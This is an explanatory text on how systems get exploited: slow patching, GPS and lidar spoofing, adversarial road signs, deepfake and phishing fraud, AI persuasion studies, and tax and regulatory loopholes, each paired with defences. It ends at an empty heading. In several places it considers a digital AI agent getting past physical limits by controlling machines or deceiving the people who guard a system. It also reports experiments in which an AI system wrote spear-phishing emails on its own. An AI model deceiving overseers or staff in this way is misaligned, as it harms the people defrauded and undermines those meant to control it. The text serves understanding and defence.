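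Many organisations don't want every program to update itself. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Banks and hospitals that test updates before installing them protect themselves against such failures, but the testing keeps known flaws open for longer.

Organisations patch network equipment much more slowly than browsers. Attackers began using a flaw in IOS XE, the system that runs many Cisco routers and switches, 30 days before it became public, and the average organisation in Qualys's data then took 263 days to close it. Updating a router often disconnects everyone who depends on it, so administrators delay. These devices also usually can't run ordinary security software, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that spies have stayed hidden on some of them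 for nearly 400 days. Verizon found that the share of breaches involving network devices rose from 1.5% to 5% in a year, though part of the increase is due to a change in how it classifies cases.

Medical and industrial machines can take even longer to patch. A scanner or factory robot may stay in service for 15 years or more, often longer than the software's maker supports it. The owner may have to wait for the manufacturer to test and approve a patch, and stopping the machine costs money or delays treatment. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment in England's National Health Service, about 1% of the total, according to the UK's National Audit Office. In August 2018, almost 17 months after Microsoft released its patch, a variant of WannaCry shut down production at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. Staff had connected an infected new machine to the network without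 scanning it for viruses, and the variant spread to other equipment running unpatched Windows 7.

Owners who can't patch a machine can still put it on a separate network or block the kind of traffic an exploit needs. This can work well, but only while the separation holds, and at TSMC one new machine was enough to bypass it.

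## Spoofed satellite navigation, lidar and road signs

A patch can fix a hospital scanner, though its owner may wait years for one, but other devices have a flaw in the signal they rely on. A sensor measures a signal, such as a radio wave or a reflected laser pulse, and a program uses it to infer what the surroundings are like. Anyone who can imitate the signal can make the program infer something false, even if its code has no errors. *Spoofing* means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. *Jamming* is a cruder attack that drowns out the real signal, so the sensor gets no usable reading.

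A GPS receiver works out its position by measuring how long signals take to arrive from satellites, each of which broadcasts its own position and the time. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so each delay gives a distance, and four satellites are enough to fix the receiver's position and correct its clock. The US military has its own encrypted signal. The civil signal has a published format so that any company can build a receiver, and its original design includes no proof of who sent it. The signal is also very weak after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, so a nearby transmitter can easily be stronger.

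### The drone and the yacht

In 2012 Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, and his students used false GPS signals to take control of a drone, which UT Austin calls the first public capture of its kind. The next summer the team sailed by invitation on the White Rose of Drachs, a 213-foot yacht. About 30 miles off the coast of Italy, two students broadcast faint false signals from the upper deck, according to UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). The yacht went hundreds of yards off course, but its monitors showed no change and no alarm sounded. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* has a picture of the route.

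The spoofing equipment cost about $2,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *"Spoofers" Use Fake GPS Signals to Knock a Yacht Off Course* (2013). That figure excludes the specialists' time. The team also had the advantage of being aboard the ship, while an outsider would have had to stay within range of it.

Humphreys wrote in a supplement from the yachting association PYA (2013) that even the latest commercial receivers couldn't tell the false signals from real ones. A crew might notice the error on radar and switch the GPS off, but he warned that switching it off would cause other errors. The ship's gyrocompass, for example, uses the GPS latitude to correct itself, so it isn't a fully independent backup.

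### Interference with aircraft and ships

Spoofing is now routine near several conflict zones, but organisations that track it report very different numbers because they count different events. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who operate flights, published figures from a Zurich team's analysis in *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (2024), and a later report by the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) updated them. IATA, the airlines' trade association, summarises voluntary reports in *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) and analyses data that aircraft record automatically in *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). The figure from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, comes from RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026).

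| Source | What counts as an event | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSGROUP | A spoofed flight | January–March 2024 | 200 a day |
| OPSGROUP | A spoofed flight | April–June 2024 | 900 a day |
| GPS Spoofing Workgroup | A spoofed flight | Later in 2024 | 1,500 a day |
| IATA, voluntary reports | A report of interference | January 2023–September 2024 | 0.77 per 1,000 flights |
| IATA, recorded data | A loss of the GPS signal | 2024 | 56.1 per 1,000 flights |
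| IATA, recorded data | A loss of the GPS signal | 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 per 1,000 flights |
| EASA | A reported spoofing incident | 2025 | About 6,000 |

The workgroup describes a fivefold increase in spoofing during 2024, from 300 flights a day in the first half of the year to 1,500. That baseline doesn't match OPSGROUP's earlier figure of 900 flights a day in the second quarter, and from that level spoofing had less than doubled.

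IATA's recorded signal losses are 50 to 70 times as common as its voluntary reports. Some of these losses have natural causes, such as solar storms, so the gap isn't all unreported interference. But the RNT Foundation quotes a similar estimate for spoofing, that it happens about 50 times as often as it is reported. Multiplying EASA's 6,000 incidents by 50 gives 300,000 a year, or about 820 a day. In 2026 one of the Zurich researchers put the number of flights with GPS interference at around 900 a day, according to ABC17 News. The two figures may be close partly by chance, since they probably cover different regions and different kinds of interference.

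The recorded rate of signal loss doubled between 2021 and 2025 but hardly rose in the last year. The rate does not directly measure spoofing, and IATA is still developing a metric that does. IATA's annual safety report does separate jamming from spoofing, and Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) states that jamming rose 67% and spoofing 193% since 2023.

IATA (2026) counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 106,000 a day, so 900 affected flights a day would be slightly under 1%. The share varies by route, and long-haul airlines say that almost all their flights from Europe to Asia and the Middle East experience some interference.

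Airliners affected by satellite navigation spoofing are probably not its intended targets. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the positions that aircraft broadcast and found airliners that seemed to be flying in circles over Russia, Myanmar and the border between India and Pakistan. The false circles near Smolensk move at about the speed of a long-range attack drone, much slower than a cruising airliner. In Myanmar, most are less than 200 metres across, which suggests a defence against small commercial drones. IATA says that armed forces are the largest source of deliberate interference. In most of these cases, therefore, governments with powerful transmitters are disrupting everyone in range, rather than an attacker steering a chosen aircraft.

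The side effects are still serious. An aircraft's terrain-warning system compares its position with a map, so a false position can set off an urgent command to pull up when there is no mountain ahead. Captain Ron Hay, who heads an international pilots' federation, told reporters that crews may stop trusting the warnings. IATA found that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover after interference, and the GPS Spoofing Workgroup warns that a receiver may appear to work normally while holding false data. The RNT Foundation says interference has already caused deaths.

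But for both aircraft and ships, fooling the sensor has been much easier than causing an accident. Most spoofed flights land safely. At 900 a day, about 330,000 flights a year meet interference, while IATA's 2025 accident rate implies about 51 airline accidents worldwide from all causes. Crews have other instruments and controllers to guide them. Ships' crews can also navigate by sight. In June 2025, when jamming affected an estimated 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz, many would cross only in daylight and traffic fell by 20%, according to Inside GNSS.

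### Lidar

Lidar, which many self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, also infers distance from time. It fires a laser pulse and measures the time $\Delta t$ until the reflection returns. If $c$ is the speed of light, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

If a lidar pulse's reflection arrives 100 nanoseconds earlier or later, the object's measured position shifts by 15 metres. An attacker with a laser can try to make the lidar detect objects that aren't there or miss real ones.

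Most early experiments used a single lidar model, the VLP-16, which fires in a predictable pattern. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, examined nine commercial models. On the VLP-16 they could add more than 6,000 false points in the shape of a car or a person, compared with about 200 in earlier work. The VLP-16 was the only model on which they could control the shape. Newer models vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern (fingerprinting). When Sato and colleagues simulated random timing, the success rate of fake objects fell from at least 88% to at most 34% for most of the object-detection programs they tried.

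Manufacturers had added these features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, and they only partly protect against attackers. An attacker can hide real objects by flooding a lidar with pulses, without knowing its timing, and this cruder attack also worked on newer models. Current fingerprinting reduced the success of fake objects by only about 3%. More complex fingerprinting would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

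Until recently, lidar spoofing attacks had worked only at short range on slow or stationary targets. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes an attack on a car driving at 60 km/h, starting when the car was 110 metres away. The attack hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. A different attack, on a newer lidar with fingerprinting, always worked beyond 40 metres but only about half the time between 20 and 30 metres, where the detection program missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack.

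A person was driving the car in those tests. To test the whole system, the researchers used a development vehicle with an older lidar, running the open-source driving program Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car when there was no interference, but drove into it at no more than 5 km/h when under attack. This shows that false lidar data can lead to a crash, but the researchers didn't test a commercial robotaxi, which may have defences that Autoware lacks.

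### Road signs

Cars also read road signs with cameras and neural networks. Researchers have designed stickers and posters that make a network fail to detect a sign or detect one that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports attacks that consistently fooled the sign-reading system of one commercial car. Most other studies tested only research models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four recent cars from popular brands. The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They recreated the attacks on two research models, printed the patterns, and drove each car past the altered signs three times. They didn't know what software the cars used, so they relied on a pattern designed for one network also fooling another.

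| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Successful combinations on cars on sale |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Success on research models poorly predicted success on cars. The attack with the best published results failed every time, while the attack with the worst published results worked on one car in all three runs. The two attacks that worked both fooled the same car's stop-sign detection. None of the attacks hid a speed-limit sign from any car.

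Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for some of the failures. Three of the four cars remember a sign by its location. After seeing a sign for as little as a second, they still remembered it a minute after the researchers had covered it, and forgot it only after driving past the spot. Suppose a car has $n$ independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and the attack fools it on each with probability $p$. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time, but a fake sign has to work only once:

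$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 50\%$ and $n = 5$, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory in tests on research models, the average success rate for hiding fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

Memory of stop signs can't fully explain why attacks fail, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, while the car that two attacks fooled had it. The manufacturers' networks may differ too much from the research models for the attacks to work, but nobody outside the companies can check.

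The 6.67% also shouldn't be applied to attacks in general, because Wang and colleagues tested the cars only against attacks that hide signs, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. A faster car would have less time to recognise a sign, which might make hiding easier. Fake signs may be a bigger problem than hidden ones. On research models whose details the attacker didn't know, one method produced a fake sign 64.2% of the time but hid a real one only 12.4% of the time.

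### Defences

The most direct defence for satellite navigation is to let receivers check who sent a signal. Galileo, the EU's system, began offering this to the public in 2025. Its satellites send a short code computed from each message with a secret key, and reveal the key only when it is too late to use it for a forgery. The receiver then uses the key to check the code. This stops attackers from inventing messages, but it can't fully protect against rebroadcasting real signals with a delay, because their contents are still authentic. It also doesn't prevent jamming, and it helps only receivers that support it. Aircraft still get the positions they broadcast from a GPS signal without this protection.

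Checking whether readings are plausible requires no new signal. Lo and colleagues detect spoofing when an aircraft seems to jump farther than it could fly, or when its GPS altitude suddenly departs from the altitude measured by its pressure sensor. A receiver could also reject such readings. But a limit loose enough to allow for normal errors will miss a gradual change like the one on the yacht.

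Inertial sensors, which track a vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, use no outside signal that someone could fake. Their small errors add up, so an airliner relying on them may drift by a mile or so in an hour, which is acceptable over an ocean but not for a landing in cloud. They also have to be kept separate from GPS to serve as a check on it, because many systems use GPS to correct the drift, and GPS errors can then affect the inertial position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses inertial sensors to check a lidar-based position. The method detected spoofing accurately and limited the resulting error, even against a new attack designed by the same researchers.

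A car can also compare lidar with cameras and radar. An attacker would then have to fool several sensors consistently, although researchers have found attacks on each of them and extra sensors cost money. Detecting lidar jamming is easier than recovering the real data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the jammed data as nearly random, with no way to tell false points from real ones in the finished map. But a car can detect that the whole map has turned to noise, and slow down.

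When satellite navigation fails, aircraft can fall back on older navigation aids, such as radio beacons on the ground. The UN's aviation agency asks countries to keep enough of these aids for this purpose, in a resolution that IATA (2024) quotes. They cost money to maintain, and satellite navigation had seemed to make many of them unnecessary.

### Slow repairs and physical access

Mozilla can send a corrected Firefox to its users within days. Before airlines can replace a navigation receiver, the industry has to agree on a standard, and manufacturers then have to design the receiver and certify it for each type of aircraft. Airlines fit it when a plane is out of service, and a plane may fly for 25 years or more. IATA lists the standards for more robust receivers as still in progress. The EU's plan for a similar repair, replacing altimeters that 5G phone networks might disturb, runs into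 the 2030s, according to IATA's *Safety Operations Update*. Changing the old civil GPS signal would be even harder, because receivers everywhere depend on its format.

Lines of code are the wrong unit for counting these flaws, because a single flaw in the design of a satellite navigation signal, its lack of authentication, affects an enormous number of receivers. For road signs, Wang and colleagues found a usable flaw in one of the five sign-reading functions they tested, but five is too small a sample to give a general rate.

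Finding the GPS flaw takes almost no effort because it is public knowledge, but finding a sign that fools a particular car takes longer. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours to test 14 signs three times each on one car, or about three minutes per run. At that speed, the 380 million games of hide-and-seek played before box surfing appeared would take more than 2,000 years. An attacker can search much faster on a research model, but most of the resulting patterns failed on real cars, just as behaviour learned in a simulator can fail on a real robot.

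Failed attempts take more effort and are riskier than they are in software. Someone has to carry equipment to the right place, where police or a passer-by may notice it, and anyone with the right antennas can locate a radio transmitter. These risks are small for an army that jams from its own territory.

A purely digital agent has no transmitter, laser or poster, and no physical presence at the roadside. To exploit these flaws, it would have to control a suitable machine or get a person to help. It could also alter sensor readings by breaking into a car's computer, but that would exploit a software flaw instead.

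## Deceiving people who guard a system

A digital agent that needs a person's help may be able to get it by deception. *Social engineering* means tricking someone with legitimate access into using it for an outsider, for example by paying a false invoice or typing a password into a fake login page. The exploitable flaw is usually in the procedure, though the person may also have been careless. The procedure accepts as proof of identity something an outsider can copy, such as a name on an email or a familiar voice. The civil GPS signal has a similar weakness because outsiders can imitate it.

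In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer, inviting him to a video meeting about a confidential transaction. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, describes the meeting as a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of real people), which police believe the fraudsters made from public video clips. The fraudsters had recorded it in advance, so the employee never had a real conversation with anyone. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

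Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) puts the total at $25.6 million and reports that he was suspicious at first. Police received a report on 29 January, after all 15 transfers had gone through (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the fraud didn't compromise any company systems. An authorised employee ordered the payments, so no software patch would have stopped them. Greig also thinks such frauds are more common than most people believe. Hong Kong police had recorded only three deepfake cases by the end of May 2024, but companies have obvious reasons not to report them.

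### People in breach statistics

People played a part in 62% of the breaches in Verizon's latest annual report, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. The share was around 60% the year before (Security Management, *Verizon 2025 DBIR*, 2025).

This "human element" includes much more than deception. In the 2025 report, it consisted of abuse of passwords and other credentials (32%), social engineering (23%) and errors (14%), with some overlap (DomainTools). In the 2026 report, social engineering accounted for 16% of breach patterns, according to NINJIO, a company that sells security training.

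Verizon counts only breaches, and a phishing email that someone deletes isn't a breach, so none of these percentages shows how often attempts to deceive people succeed.

### How many people click

*Phishing* is sending fraudulent messages to get recipients to click a link, open a file or reveal a password, and *spear phishing* tailors the message to a particular person. Experiments can measure the success rates of these attacks because the researchers know how many messages they sent.

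Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly divided 101 people into four groups. The first group received an ordinary phishing email, and 12% clicked the link. The second received an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an AI system searched the internet for information about each person and wrote a personal email without human help. In that group, 54% clicked. In the fourth group, where a person could correct the AI's work, 56% clicked.

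With about 25 people per group, these percentages mean roughly 3 clicks in the first group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. The AI's emails clearly got more clicks than the ordinary email, but their true click rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%, so the experiment can't show whether they get more or fewer than the experts' emails. The participants, mostly from universities, had also signed up for a study and told the researchers what they worked on. They expected targeted marketing emails, which probably made them less suspicious of a stranger who knew their field.

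Researching and writing a personalized phishing email took a person about 34 minutes, while the AI did it for about four cents. With another cent to send each email, an attacker using the AI would have paid about nine cents per click.

The AI models in that experiment are two years old, and newer work doesn't provide an updated click rate. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants saw either three AI-written spear-phishing emails or three real ones, along with two harmless emails, and rated how suspicious they looked. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't send the emails to their intended targets. A low suspicion rating suggests an email is convincing, but people may behave differently with an email in their own inbox.

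*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial on ordinary employees. It covered eight months, ten simulated phishing emails and 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. The click rate ranged from 1.8% for an email about a password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

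On average, about 13% of recipients clicked on each phishing email. If every employee had been equally likely to click each time, about 65% would have clicked at least once in eight months. The actual figure is only a little lower, so although some people are more prone to clicking than others, the clicks came from many employees rather than a small gullible group.

### From a click to a loss

A click is only one step in an attack. The email has to get past the mail filter, and the recipient has to open it, click, and usually enter a password. The attacker then has to log in with that password and do harm before anyone intervenes. At UC San Diego Health, the security team set the filters to let the test emails through, and the trial didn't measure whether people would have entered a password.

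Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click earns a phisher money, so they used figures from legitimate marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. In the example below, the opening and clicking rates together give the 54% from their AI group, and the other rates are invented.

| Step | Share that succeeds | Remaining from 10,000 emails |
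|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the filter | 50% | 5,000 |
| The recipient opens it | 90% | 4,500 |
| The recipient clicks the link | 60% | 2,700 |
| The recipient enters a password | 40% | 1,080 |
| The attacker logs in with it | 10% | 108 |
| The attacker causes a loss | 20% | about 22 |

More than half of the people who receive the email click, but only about 0.2% of emails lead to a loss. If the recipients' chances are independent, an attacker who emails ten people has about a 2% chance of causing at least one loss. The chance passes 50% at 321 recipients and reaches about 88% at 1,000. At five cents each, 321 emails cost about $16, excluding the cost of building the AI system and the attacker's work after a click.

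Real recipients aren't fully independent, because one employee who reports a phishing email can get it removed from everyone's inbox. A large campaign is more likely to reach someone careless, but also someone who will report it. Failed attempts cost the sender little money, but they can alert the defenders.

### Persuasion is not the same as deception

AI systems can also answer people's doubts as they arise in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and AI raised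 it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, fundraisers from a company that had collected donations for the charity raised an average of 6.6 pence more per person, and AI raised 21.3 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent about eight hours training with a coaching tool. An AI posing as someone's colleague would have to write at a similar speed and length to be believable. It would still be a skilled persuader, and an attacker could run many copies at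 once.

The experiments don't show how well AI would do against someone guarding a system. The participants had volunteered for a conversation, and changing their minds broke no rule and cost them at most £1. An employee who controls a company's payments may have a procedure to follow, colleagues to ask and a job to lose, and can stop replying. Hackenburg and colleagues add that authentication systems may keep an AI from reaching the people it is supposed to persuade.

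Participants were mostly unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The effects had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That decline offers little protection against fraud, because a victim only has to believe the story until the money is gone.

### Can people be patched?

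Training affects people unevenly, whereas a software patch makes the same change to every copy of a program. The UC San Diego Health trial had a control group and four training groups of about 3,950 employees each. Employees in the training groups who clicked a simulated phishing link saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, while those in the control group saw an error message. On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, while the choice of email made a difference of up to 29 points.

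The annual security course didn't seem to help either. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. All staff had to take the course, so the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

One problem was that people hardly looked at the material shown after a click. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later. Ho and colleagues point out that employees who finished the static pages showed no such improvement, which suggests that the exercise itself helped, and not just that more conscientious employees finished it. It is unclear whether the exercise would also help people who now close the page.

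If training reduced clicks by a tenth, roughly what the trial found, the attacker in the example above would need about 360 recipients rather than 321 for an even chance of causing a loss. If a better login system instead cut the attacker's chance of logging in from 10% to 1%, the attacker would need about 3,200.

Hardware security keys can protect an account even when an employee is deceived. A key is a small device that proves the user's identity only to the web address where the user registered it. If an employee tries to log in to a fake site, however convincing, the key gives the attacker nothing that works on the real one. Codes sent by text message are weaker, because a deceived person can type the code into the fake page and the attacker can use it immediately. Ho and colleagues recommend hardware keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, though they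 note that both have usability problems.

About 37% of organisations don't require even a second proof of identity for administrator accounts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *65% of Financial Services Breaches, Thefts Include Human Element* (2026). Where logins are stronger, attackers can still target the help desk that replaces lost keys, so the replacement procedure has to be equally strict.

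AI can also help filter messages. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable in most offices. Attackers can also adapt their messages. The researchers kept revising their own ordinary phishing email until every mail program they tested accepted it.

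When an employee who is already logged in believes a fake request is real, as happened at Arup, a *call-back rule* helps where stronger logins and better filters do not. Before making an unusual payment, the employee has to phone the person who supposedly requested it, using a number the company has on file rather than one from the message. ThePrint lists this among emerging best practices against deepfakes, and Hong Kong police also recommend confirming payment requests by phone. A call to the real chief financial officer before the first of the 15 transfers would probably have ended the fraud.

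The police also suggest asking a caller to turn their head and watching for distortions in the image. This would have exposed the recording at Arup, but it relies on the employee's judgement and on the limits of current technology. Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, though it wasn't very convincing. Better tools will make such flaws harder to spot, but a call-back doesn't depend on how realistic the video is.

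The rule depends on employees following it even when someone who seems to be their boss says that a payment is urgent and secret. A company can make the rule harder to skip by setting its payment system to hold large transfers until a second person has made the call. This delays legitimate payments, and managers may demand exceptions, which an attacker can then request too. The company also needs to protect its list of phone numbers, because anyone who gets a false number onto it will receive the call.

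## Loopholes in tax law and regulation

The fraudsters who deceived Arup's employee committed a crime, but people can also get money out of a system while following its written rules. A *loophole* is an exploitable flaw in the wording of a rule. A law has to define what it taxes or limits, and someone may find an arrangement that falls outside the definition but has the same result as what the law covers.

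The United States charges a 25% tariff on imported delivery vans and 2.5% on passenger cars. From 2009, Ford shipped vans from Turkey with cheap rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. On a hypothetical $20,000 van, the seats would cut the tariff from $5,000 to $500. A US trade court accepted this, but an appeals court rejected it in 2019, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims.

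### A tax loss without a real loss

Around 2000, advisers sold wealthy clients a US tax shelter known as Son-of-BOSS. It exploited the rules for *basis*, which is roughly the amount a taxpayer has invested in an asset. The taxable gain or loss on a sale is the price minus the basis, so someone who inflates the basis can report a loss without losing money.

Tax Notes describes a simple version in which a taxpayer borrows $3,000 under a loan agreement that states a principal of only $2,000. The lender makes up the difference by charging an inflated interest rate. The taxpayer then puts the $3,000 into a partnership, which takes over the loan.

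The taxpayer's share of the partnership is now worth about nothing, because the partnership has $3,000 in cash and a debt that will cost about $3,000 to pay off. The taxpayer's basis rises by the $3,000 contributed and falls by the debt the partnership took over. The taxpayer counts only the debt's stated principal of $2,000, which leaves a basis of $1,000. Selling the share for nothing then produces a $1,000 loss on paper, which saves $400 of tax on other income at a 40% tax rate.

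The IRS (the US tax authority) describes another version, in which the taxpayer buys options for $1,000 and sells almost identical ones for slightly less. A partnership takes over both. The taxpayer includes the cost of the purchased options in the basis but ignores the obligation on the sold ones, arguing that it doesn't count as a liability.

### Bank capital

*Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging an activity to get better treatment under a rule without changing the activity's substance. It exploits a difference between two legal treatments rather than between two prices.

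Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank with $100 million of ordinary business loans generally needed at least $8 million of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The bank could instead move the loans to a *conduit*, a separate company that paid for them by borrowing from investors for a few weeks or months at a time. To reassure the investors, the bank guaranteed repayment.

If the bank guaranteed the investors against bad loans, it still needed the full $8 million in capital. But US regulators considered it much safer for the bank to guarantee short-term *liquidity*, meaning cash if the conduit couldn't renew its borrowing, so from 2004 they required only a tenth as much capital, or $0.8 million. In practice the two guarantees were similar, because the conduit's debts came due so quickly that investors could usually get their money back before the loans officially defaulted.

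Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that commercial banks had used conduits for assets worth $1.3 trillion. Banks with less capital did more to structure their guarantees to reduce their capital requirements. An earlier version of the paper reported that most of the losses in the crisis stayed with the banks. Regulators knew about these guarantees when they set the lower requirement, so their mistake was partly in judging the risk, not just in wording the rule.

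### Cum-ex

In *cum-ex* trades, investors reclaimed dividend tax that nobody had paid. Participants said they were using a loophole, but German courts eventually decided that the trades were a crime.

German companies withheld tax of about 25% from dividends, and some shareholders could reclaim it using a certificate from their bank. Suppose a block of shares is worth €1,100 just before a €100 dividend (cum dividend) and €1,000 just after it (ex dividend):

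1. Anna owns the shares. She receives €75 and a certificate for the €25 that the company withheld.
2. Just before the dividend, Ben sells Clara the same number of shares for €1,100, although he doesn't own any yet.
3. After the dividend, Ben buys Anna's shares for €1,000 and delivers them to Clara. He also pays Clara €75 because she was expecting a dividend.
4. Clara's bank treats the €75 as a dividend on which tax has been withheld, and gives her a certificate for another €25.

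Anna and Clara each reclaim €25 and break even. Ben makes €25, and the tax office receives €25 but pays out €50. In practice, the participants arranged the trades in advance and shared the profit.

The traders' lawyers argued that a buyer became the owner for tax purposes as soon as the sale was agreed, so two people could own the same shares at once and both claim the tax refund. Germany's banking association had told the finance ministry about the problem in 2002. An amendment that took effect in 2007 covered only sales through German banks, so traders used foreign ones. Some defendants later argued that lawmakers had knowingly left this loophole. The trades remained possible in their original form until 2012, when Germany made the banks that issued the tax certificates responsible for withholding the tax.

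Estimates of Germany's losses from cum-ex are often around €10 billion. A group of news organisations published a figure of €150 billion in 2021, but it covers several countries, two decades and other kinds of dividend trade.

In 2020 a court in Bonn convicted two British traders. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2021, ruling that claiming a refund of tax that nobody had withheld was tax evasion. Hanno Berger, a lawyer who had promoted the trades, received an eight-year sentence in 2022. If the courts are right, the exploitable flaw was in the refund procedure and not in the tax law itself. Tax offices accepted certificates that they could not match to payments.

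### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests more clearly broke a rule. Schneier's Belfer Center essay describes how the cars' software detected official tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. US law explicitly banned such "defeat devices", and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

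The company did exploit a flaw in how regulators enforced the rule. The laboratory test followed a fixed pattern that software could detect, much as Ofria's digital organisms detected the fixed inputs of his test. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and exposed the difference from the laboratory results. The EU added road tests to its approval process in 2017.

The EU also bans defeat devices but allows exceptions to protect the engine. Some other carmakers used these exceptions to justify weaker emissions controls in ordinary cool weather. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the exceptions narrowly in 2020 and 2022, which ruled out most of these designs.

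### How quickly governments respond

Tax authorities first need to find out that a loophole exists. In the United States, taxpayers and their advisers must report any use of a "listed" transaction or face penalties. This duty resembles vulnerability disclosure in software, except that the people exploiting the flaw have to report themselves. The IRS listed the Son-of-BOSS tax shelter on 5 September 2000, according to an IRS (2003) notice to its lawyers.

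Closing a tax loophole can take days or many years. In December 2017 Congress capped the property tax deduction from 2018, and people rushed to pay their 2018 bills early to avoid the cap. Within a week, the IRS had ruled that this usually wouldn't work. A loophole in the partnership basis rules took much longer to close. The IRS announced in 1999 that it would act, proposed a rule in January 2001 and issued the final version in March 2002, although only one person had sent written comments on the proposal (Tax Notes, *IRS Publishes Final Regs on Partnership Basis Adjustments*). Ireland announced in 2014 that it would end the "Double Irish", which let technology companies move profits to tax havens, but allowed existing users to keep it until the end of 2020.

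Governments also have general rules that can stop a scheme before anyone has amended the law. One is the *economic-substance doctrine*, which courts used for decades before Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Under this doctrine, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The loan shelter fails because its $1,000 loss exists only on paper. The IRS tells its examiners to use this doctrine, among other arguments, against losses from an inflated basis.

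Many countries have a *general anti-abuse rule* with a similar aim. Britain's 2013 rule applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Like Mozilla's decision to lock shared objects by default, such rules can block schemes that nobody has thought of yet, but they also make the law less predictable for honest taxpayers.

The minimum tax agreed through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, limits how much tax a scheme can avoid. If a large multinational pays less than 15% tax on its profits in one country, another country can collect the difference. Suppose it has moved $100 million of profit to a country where it pays 5%. Ignoring an allowance for staff and buildings, another country can collect $10 million, whichever loophole the company used to move the profit.

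### Undoing the gain afterwards

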